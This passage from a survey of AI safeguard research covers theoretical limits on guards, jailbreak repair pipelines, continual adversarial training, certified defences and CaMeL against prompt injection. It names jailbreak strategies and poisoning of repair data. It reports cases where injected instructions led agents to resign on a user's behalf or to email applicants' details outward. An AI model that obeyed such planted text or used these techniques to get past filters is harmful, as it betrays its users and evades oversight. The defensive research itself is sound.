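
In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a limit on exact guards, which are filters that block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any text of any length, an exact guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks the policy.

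An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly enforce a ban on all programs that would delete a file when run. Someone could write a program that runs a second program and deletes a file if the second one finishes. To judge the first program, a guard would have to determine whether the second finishes, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. Under a policy like this, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

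This still leaves a lot that defenders can do. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard always exists when outputs have a maximum length, though it may be hard to find or slow to run. Ball and colleagues instead considered how much computation a filter needs. The average error rate can also be very low even when there are infinitely many errors, because nearly all of them may be on texts that hardly ever occur. And a monitor that watches a program as it runs can exactly enforce the ban on deleting files by stopping the program just before it deletes one.

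### Learning from attacks nobody specified

In the proof for finite surfaces, developers close attacks one at a time or in regions given in advance. A learner may be able to generalise further from each attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied how many successful attacks such a learner would need. Their learner doesn't know the perturbation set, but the attacker knows the set and the current classifier. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, then updates its classifier.

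A simple case shows why the number of successful attacks can be small. Suppose there are H candidate classifiers, and at least one of them is right on every input the attacker can produce. The learner answers by majority vote among the remaining candidates. Whenever an attack succeeds, at least half of those candidates were wrong, and the learner discards the wrong ones. The candidate that is always right is never discarded, so at most log₂ H attacks can succeed. With a million candidates, the limit is 19, even if the perturbation set contains billions of inputs.

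For other types of classifier, the limit is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force the best possible learner to make. It can be infinite even for very simple classifiers, such as those that label every number above some real-valued cut-off "yes" and every other number "no". An adversary can always choose a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. Montasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid this kind of dependence entirely, even if it is given the exact distribution of ordinary inputs.

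For real networks, the guarantee gives little indication of how soon the attacks end. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the simple argument allows up to 16 billion successful attacks. The learner would also have to consult every remaining setting before each answer. And the proof assumes that some setting classifies every input correctly, but no known network for photographs does this.

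Most developers want to finish training a model before they release it, rather than retrain it after each successful attack. Montasser and colleagues show how to learn a classifier that resists nearly all attacks in the set, provided that the Littlestone dimension is finite and developers have an automated attacker that finds a mistake whenever there is one. Real attack programs such as PGD sometimes miss mistakes. Developers can keep updating the classifier until it survives a long run of attacks from such a program, but the guarantee then covers only that program in its current form, and a stronger attack may succeed much more often.

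### Learning from past attacks or planning ahead

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) found conditions under which responding to attacks works about as well as looking for weaknesses in advance, the approach many security experts recommend. In their model, a company divides a security budget among the routes an attacker could take. The more it spends on a route, the more an attack along that route costs the attacker.

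They compare a planner with a reactive defender. The planner knows every attack route and what each target is worth to the attacker, but has to divide the budget at the start and cannot change the division later. The reactive defender learns about a route only when someone attacks through it, then gradually moves money towards the routes that attackers use. The attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget before each attack.

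Over T attacks on a system with E routes, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed plan by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + s)/T

where s is the average amount that one unit of spending adds to the cost of an attack. With 1,000 routes and s = 1, the difference is at most 26% of the budget after 100 attacks and 2% after 10,000.

A reactive defender can also do better than a planner who doesn't know which targets are valuable. If only one of 100 targets is valuable, the planner might put 1% of the budget on each, while the reactive defender learns from the attacks which one matters.

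The theorem compares two defenders and doesn't show that either is safe. If an attacker takes a new route each time, the reactive defender always defends each route too late. But a planner who spreads the budget evenly over 1,000 routes makes each attack cost only a thousandth of the budget, which may be hardly any better than reacting late.

Barth and colleagues assume that the company can survive individual attacks, observe them afterwards and move its budget freely. They also assume that spending gradually makes attacks more expensive but never fully closes a route. The model therefore suits a spam filter much better than a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon, where a single successful attack may be a disaster.

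They advise defenders to take all past attacks into account but give older ones less weight, so as not to overreact to the latest attack. The spam filters in Dalvi and colleagues' game were trained on only the latest round of mail, which is the mistake this advice is meant to prevent.

### When attacking stops paying

Developers may not need to close every attack if they can make searching for one unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a single vulnerability. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m, and an attacker who spends effort a finds it at rate ra. If the attacker wins, the exploit works until the defender repairs it, which happens at rate μ and so takes 1/μ on average. While it works, it earns the attacker v per unit of time. Each unit of effort costs c, so the attacker's expected profit is

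U(a) = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The fraction is the attacker's chance of winning the race. It rises more and more slowly as effort increases, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no larger amount will. Near a = 0, each unit of effort earns vr/(mμ) and costs c. The attacker therefore stays away if

m × μ ≥ vr/c

Suppose v = 4 and r = c = 1, so the threshold is 4. If the defender's rates are both 1, the attacker does best by choosing a = 1, winning half of the races and making an average profit of 1. The defender can deter the attacker by raising either rate to 4, or both to 2. If both kinds of capability cost the same, raising both to 2 is cheapest.

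Repair after a successful attack therefore matters as much for deterrence as finding the vulnerability first. Repair can also be worthwhile when it deters nobody. In one numerical example, a defender who could pay only for discovery lost the race to find the vulnerability 58% of the time, as did one who could also pay for repair. An exploit worked for an expected 0.58 units of time against the first defender and 0.25 against the second.

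Full deterrence may also cost more than it saves. Suppose the defender in the first example loses 8 for each unit of time that an exploit works. Full deterrence is then best only if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1, or an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25. Otherwise the defender does better by accepting some attacks.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured v, r and c for attacks on a real language model. The threshold model also assumes that an exploit is worth more the longer it works. That is reasonable for sending spam or stealing data, but someone who needs one set of weapon instructions gets the full benefit at once, so a repair an hour later is too late. If automation doubles r and halves c, the threshold rises fourfold, and the defender has to double both rates to keep up.

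### When both sides get faster

If r, m and μ all double in this model, the threshold doubles but the defender's product quadruples, so the defender gains. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less encouraging result for software vulnerabilities. In its model, attackers who exploit a vulnerability attract others, much as a jailbreak might spread once people start sharing it.

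The number of attackers grows at the rate at which each attracts new ones minus the rate at which attackers use the exploit and leave. On the defender's side, someone has to discover the vulnerability, which then waits in a queue for a patch. The effective patching rate is the rate at which the defender can patch minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities arrive.

Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per vulnerability is finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers, g, is lower than both the discovery rate, d, and the effective patching rate. After time t, the number of attackers has grown roughly as e^(gt), and the chance that a vulnerability is still undiscovered is e^(−dt). When g is at least as large as d, the few vulnerabilities that stay undiscovered for a very long time are exposed to so many attackers that the expected number of exploits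 is infinite.

In their example, AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive and attract others, as well as the defender's discovery and patching rates:

| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per vulnerability | 34 | No upper limit |

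Patching, the initial bottleneck, improves sixfold. But discovery only doubles, while the growth in attackers nearly quadruples because they still leave at the old rate of 0.25.

The result depends on which rates stay fixed. If attackers also left twice as fast and new vulnerabilities arrived twice as often, everything would happen at double speed and the average would still be 34. An infinite average is also impossible in reality, because the number of attackers is limited. Cosandal and colleagues include a second model in which interest in a vulnerability fades over time and the average stays finite. The example shows that equal improvements on both sides needn't cancel out, but not that faster AI generally favours attackers.

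For a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity, the defender provably does best by making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. A developer who can patch a jailbreak within an hour but takes a month to notice it gains little from patching faster.

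## Repairing quickly without undoing earlier repairs

Developers who expect attackers to keep finding openings can try to close each one before many people have used it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as an alternative to building a fixed defence that withstands every jailbreak. It notes that a decade of research brought limited progress in defending image classifiers, and that people publicly broke some of the best defences for language models within hours of their release. Quick repair doesn't require developers to predict attacks, but someone has to notice each successful attack, and the repair has to generalise from very few examples without undoing earlier repairs.

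### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Rapid Response puts an input filter in front of a language model and updates the filter as follows:

1. A jailbreak gets past the filter, and the model gives a harmful answer. A check that is too slow to run during the conversation detects this afterwards.
2. Another language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and they generated 1,000 variants per strategy.
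3. The developers train the filter further on the original jailbreak, the variants and a collection of harmless prompts.
4. They adjust the score at which the filter refuses a prompt, to keep its refusal rate where it was. Without this step, the filter could stop more jailbreaks simply by refusing more of everything.

The benchmark for this method covers six jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues also prepared a variant that was not in the filter's training data.

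| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites a request until it works | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a program or table to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
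| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with invented exchanges | Uses more of them |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

They compared five ways to repair the system:

- training the filter further, as in the steps above
- having a language model write search patterns that match the jailbreaks
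- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the filter the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new prompt
- adding a protective text to the end of each prompt

Training the filter further worked best. Averaged over three language models, training on one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Search patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, probably because they match the wording of a prompt.

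Proliferation accounts for much of the result. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on only one example per strategy, about 12% of all the test attacks still worked. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40%. So one observed attack can be enough to block a fairly wide range of related attacks.

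### Would it hold against someone who adapts?

Peng and colleagues meant the unseen variants to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak after a repair. But they wrote the variants in advance, so the benchmark is a fixed test set. An attacker could try one variant after another against the repaired filter, or switch to a seventh strategy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it.

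*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a test of defences that are not updated. One adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended AI agent, 97.9% when the agent had the Llama Guard 3 filter, and 93.4% when it had a defence that looks up stored safety rules. These results support updating filters, but they also suggest how exposed a system may be between updates.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a more direct test, which reran the attacker against a guard for AI agents after its developers had improved it using earlier attacks. Attack success fell in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy and data flow but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest category. The attacker had just three rounds to refine each attack, so a more persistent one might do better. The guard also didn't change during the test, so the results don't show whether further repairs would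 have kept up with the attacker.

Attackers can target the repair process itself. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planting a few doctored examples among the jailbreaks that developers collect can make the retrained filter refuse harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. This matters in practice because, according to the paper, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards.

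Quick repair, like any defence that reacts to attacks, may not be enough when a single answer can do substantial harm. Peng and colleagues expect it to work better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when people usually try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous. It also helps if most people who find jailbreaks report them.

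### When two repairs conflict

A repair can undo an earlier one for two reasons. First, the new training may change parameters that the old repair relied on, because nothing in the new training data keeps them in place. Developers can prevent this by also training on the old attacks. Second, the two attacks may conflict, so that no model can resist both.

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that such conflicts exist in a simple statistical setting. Suppose a classifier has to answer "yes" or "no", and each input has one strong feature and 1,000 faint ones. The strong feature is +1 in a "yes" input and −1 in a "no" input, while the faint ones scatter around +0.1 in a "yes" input and −0.1 in a "no" input.

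One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. It lowers all the faint features of a "yes" input, so that they scatter around −0.1. A second attacker can change only one feature, but by up to 2, and raises the strong feature of a "no" input from −1 to +1. The two altered inputs look alike, with a strong feature of +1 and faint features around −0.1, but their correct answers differ, so no classifier can get both right. A classifier can resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the faint ones.

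Tramèr and Boneh also proposed training on several attacks at once, using either the average loss across attacks or the loss under the worst attack for each picture. Maini and colleagues (2020) combined the attacks into a single search that, at each step, makes the type of change that increases the loss most. These methods aim for the best compromise, but they can't remove the conflict when resisting one attack inherently makes a model more vulnerable to another.

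A similar problem occurs without an attacker. Image classifiers often use shortcuts, features that usually accompany the right answer, such as the background behind an object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues found that training a classifier not to use one shortcut could make it rely more on another. A developer who tested only for the first shortcut would think the repair had worked.

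### Continual robust training

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured how repairs interfere with each other. They first trained a network against one attack using ordinary adversarial training. Each time a new attack appeared, they trained the network further, with a tenth as many passes through the data as in the initial training.

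In their main experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, the first attack limited the total change to a picture, the second warped the picture by shifting pixels slightly, the third limited the change to each pixel, and the last altered colours. When the researchers trained on only the newest attack each time, the repair against warping hardly lasted. It raised accuracy on warped pictures from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy fell to 11.2% after the next repair and 3.9% after the last.

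The repair against warping lowered accuracy under the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5%, and the repair against per-pixel changes brought it back to 70.5%. The first and third attacks both make small changes to pixel values, so training against one also helps against the other.

Dai and colleagues derived a bound on how far a network's resistance to two attacks can differ. Let h(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels for picture x. Let L₁ and L₂ be its average losses under two attacks with perturbation sets C₁ and C₂, where L₁ is the larger. For n randomly chosen pictures, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

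L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (average of d₁(x) + d₂(x) over the n pictures) + M₂√(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

d₁(x) = max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, over all x′ in C₁(x), and likewise d₂(x) for C₂(x)

M₁ is an upper limit on how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for sampling error and is about 0.014 when M₂ = 1, ρ = 5% and there are 10,000 pictures.

The reasoning is simple. An attack that moves the scores by a distance d can change the loss by at most M₁ times d. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses stay close to the loss on the unaltered picture, and therefore close to each other. The researchers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

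λ × (average over training pictures of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, over all x′ in C(x))

where C is the perturbation set of the attack in use and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The bound doesn't guarantee retention, because it compares two attacks on the same network, not one attack before and after a repair. A useless network that gave every picture the same scores would also have no gap between attacks. So the evidence for the penalty comes from the experiments. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after all three repairs. "Worst of four" counts only pictures that the network got right under every attack.

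| Training at each repair | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel change | Recolouring | Worst of four | Hours for three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 7.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 10.7 |
| Random choice among known attacks | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 7.0 |
| Random choice, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 9.7 |
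| Worst known attack for each picture | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 18.1 |

Training on old attacks again, known as replay, helped more than the penalty did. Replay chooses attacks at random, favouring those on which the network currently does badly. Replay alone raised the worst-case accuracy from 2.5% to 29.4% and took no extra time. Adding the penalty raised it by a further 5.5 points.

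The penalty also increased the initial training time from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Over the whole sequence, random replay with the penalty therefore took about as long as training on the worst known attack without it, and the resulting network was slightly less robust in the worst case. But each repair took around 3 hours instead of up to 8.5, which matters if attackers are exploiting the weakness until the repair is finished. The penalty also helped before any repairs. After training on the first attack alone, the network with the penalty classified 31.3% of pictures correctly under the worst of the four attacks, compared with 1.2% without it.

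Replay didn't remove every trade-off. A network trained only on per-pixel attacks got about 51% right under them, compared with 37.8% for the best network in the table, though the 51% came from a slightly weaker test. Training from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and gave a worst-case accuracy of 37.4%, so the order of the repairs isn't the main problem. The four attacks may partly conflict, or a network may need to be larger to resist them all. On two other image datasets, training from scratch did better than successive repairs.

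### Replay without the old attacks

Replay is easy when developers have a program that can generate every old attack. But sometimes they have only a few examples, or privacy rules prevent them from keeping any.

In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) imitate replay using only pictures from the new attack. They add noise to these pictures, crop and rotate them, or blend them in pairs. They then penalise the network if its outputs on the resulting pictures differ from those of its previous version, which serves as a record of the earlier repairs.

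They tested this on networks that first learned to resist PGD, the attack that takes many small steps, and then a simpler single-step attack. With ordinary training, accuracy under PGD fell to 2.6% on handwritten digits and 17.1% on CIFAR-10. With the imitation of replay, it was 96.3% and 43.0%. That was as good as training on both attacks together, which gave 94.3% and 42.6%. On CIFAR-10, though, the method reduced accuracy under the newer attack from 60.2% to 52.3%.

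Learning the attacks in the opposite order caused less forgetting. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that networks can learn to handle single-step attacks without learning to resist stronger ones. Zhou and Hua tested their networks with the same two attacks they had trained on, which are closely related. Warping and per-pixel changes have much less in common, so the method might be worse at preserving a repair against warping.

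*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used a wider range of attacks and a very small memory. Its defence learns each new attack from ten pictures per class. For each class and attack, it stores only one average of the network's internal activity, and it uses these averages to retain its defence against old attacks. After nine attacks of varied types, its average accuracy over all the attacks so far had fallen from 94.5% to 78.2%. A version with enough examples and memory stayed at about 95%, so most of the forgetting seems to come from the limits on data and memory.

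The attackers in these tests knew the original classifier but not the defence, so adaptive attackers would probably have done better. Wang, Ling and colleagues also trained the defence on a long series of simulated attacks, and found that its accuracy under four unfamiliar attacks stopped improving at about 89% after 30 simulated ones. They suggest that the defence may eventually need no more repairs, but about one attack in nine still worked when further repairs of this kind stopped helping, even though the attackers weren't adapting.

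### A filter with six repairs

The simplest way to keep old repairs is to store the training data for all of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor does this when updating a small filter for language models. Once staff confirm that something is getting past the filter, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system keeps 50% to 70% of these and adds them to all the examples it kept from earlier rounds. It then trains a new filter from the same starting model, rather than adjusting the current one.

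The table shows six threats in the order the company repaired them. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its repair | Just after its repair | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
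| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The filter retained earlier repairs very well. Its score on each threat fell by at most 0.6 points between that threat's repair and the last one. But the earlier repairs hardly helped with the next threat. The first five raised the score on mathematical notation by only 11 points in total, while the sixth, which trained the filter on it, raised the score by 28. The company had chosen these threats because they were getting past the filter, so the table leaves out any new attacks that earlier repairs had stopped.

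A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues tested the repairs on real traffic and on attacks from other research, but they didn't have anyone attack the repaired filter.

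When the new subject is gambling, for example, all the harmless examples are also about gambling, such as advice against it, so the filter can't succeed by refusing everything that mentions the subject. The WARD detector for web agents, which learned to flag most pop-ups after a repair, seems to have lacked such examples. Ming and colleagues' system also keeps some examples that the current filter already gets right. When they trained only on those it got wrong or was unsure about, the repaired filter wrongly refused 8.8% of harmless prompts in the gambling test, instead of 1.5%.

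A new filter goes into use if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any old one. Because the loss is measured only against the previous version, the filter could lose 4 points on an old threat in every round and still pass, losing 24 points in total after six rounds. This didn't happen at Sangfor, but a fixed minimum score for each old threat would prevent it.

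Ming and colleagues also tested the filter described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025). It detects unusual prompts and trains on them. In its developers' tests, the filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new wave of jailbreaks. In Ming and colleagues' tests, its updates were sometimes faster than Sangfor's. But misinformation about territory or physical harm looks like ordinary text, so these two threats never triggered an update and the filter never learned to stop them.

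### Automated attackers for browsing agents

AI companies increasingly search for attacks themselves, so that they can repair a model before outsiders find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating cycle of attack and repair for a web agent. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when they worked. This attacker can test drafts in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions, before it settles on an injection. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks and uses records of them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

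In one case, OpenAI's attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used this attack to improve the agent's defences. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the repair, and it doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely.

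Companies also repair vulnerabilities found by outsiders, such as government testers and participants in reward programmes like Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforces its policies, and others led it to train its classifiers further.

By July 2026, OpenAI had moved to self-play, training its attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied collection of defending models (The Hacker News, 2026). As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Using several defenders probably also keeps it from specialising in the weaknesses of one. This process resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, where the final program beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new ones.

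GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In an earlier comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people beat the automated search. Automated attackers may have improved since then, but the people in the earlier comparison were competing for prizes, so differences between the two groups of people may explain the conflicting results as much as improvements in automation do.

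OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's attacks, failed on a prompt injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model four months older. The two models may differ in other ways, so self-play may not explain all of the improvement.

Anthropic also trains its models on prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for recognising and refusing these. It reported an attack success rate of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use, and called this a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, this result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

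In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Prompt injection has therefore become much harder against the best-defended agents. But an attacker who puts an injection on a popular web page may get thousands of attempts, one for each agent that reads the page.

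## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

Developers can sometimes defend against an attack without recognising it. They can prove that no change of a certain kind to an input alters a model's answer, design a system so that a fooled model can do little damage, or watch for the failed attempts that usually come before a successful attack.

### Proofs for small changes to pictures

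A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set alters the model's answer to a particular input. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay inside the set.

Randomised smoothing does this for large photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f and add random noise to many copies of a picture x. The smoothed classifier gives x whichever label f gives most often to the noisy copies. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within a distance R of x, where

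R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

R is a straight-line distance between pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works because moving the picture slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.3, at least 75% of the copies are still labelled "cat", for any f that gives the original percentages. At 0.64 this minimum falls to 50%, and "cat" may lose its majority.

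Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network. The program estimates them from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty. The results on ImageNet were:

| Radius | Correct, with a guarantee at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

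More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The radii are also small. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8 levels out of 255 moves the picture by about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

The certificate guarantees nothing outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. A sticker or a slight rotation can easily change a picture by more than the radius. Even within the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can also be certified.

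### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe erase-and-check, a defence for text that comes with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request. A filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. The system refuses the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as forbidden, no added string of up to 20 tokens can hide it. The filter still has to recognise forbidden requests, but not the attacks added to them.

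With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of the harmful test prompts, and the system accepted 97% of the harmless ones. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% and 98%, though its training examples came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts.

The number of checks grows quickly as the attacker gets more freedom in where to place tokens. The filter needs about 2,000 checks if the string can go anywhere in a 100-token prompt, but more than 10^20 if the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt.

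The guarantee covers the short strings of gibberish that GCG adds. It doesn't cover longer additions, such as most role-play stories, or prompts that translate, encode or reword the request, so an attacker can use one of those instead.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Developers can also assume that some text will fool the model, and limit what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this for agents that use tools such as email. It develops an earlier idea by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

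1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees the email.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them, these record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks them against a security policy before it sends anything.

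Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards mail, so the instruction has no effect, however persuasive it is. A cleverer injection might get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then try to send the reminder to the attacker, but the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

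CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests for approval will start saying yes to everything.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's designers reported that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools for tasks such as banking and travel. In later tests, CaMeL did stop nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the agent from completing many harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

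*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds. Its only feedback was how often each version had worked.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | Adaptive attack success, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
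| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Rewriting the injections raised their success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o mini, but hardly helped against CaMeL. This is good evidence that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, CaMeL reduced attack success by 1.3 percentage points while preventing about 30% of the tasks. That would be a poor trade-off for most uses, unless a stronger attacker could do much better against the undefended model.

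Some tasks are impossible under this design. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a letter from their landlord, the planning model would have to read the letter to know what to do. In other tasks, the need for an extra step becomes clear only after a tool returns its result, when the program is already fixed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL lowers success rates less when the planner is better. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

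*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, accepts this trade-off as a general principle. It recommends several designs that deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks (Willison, 2025).

### Ways round the separation

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planning model never received this instruction, but the summary included it, so it became part of the request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treats every request as trusted, and the agent also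 emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

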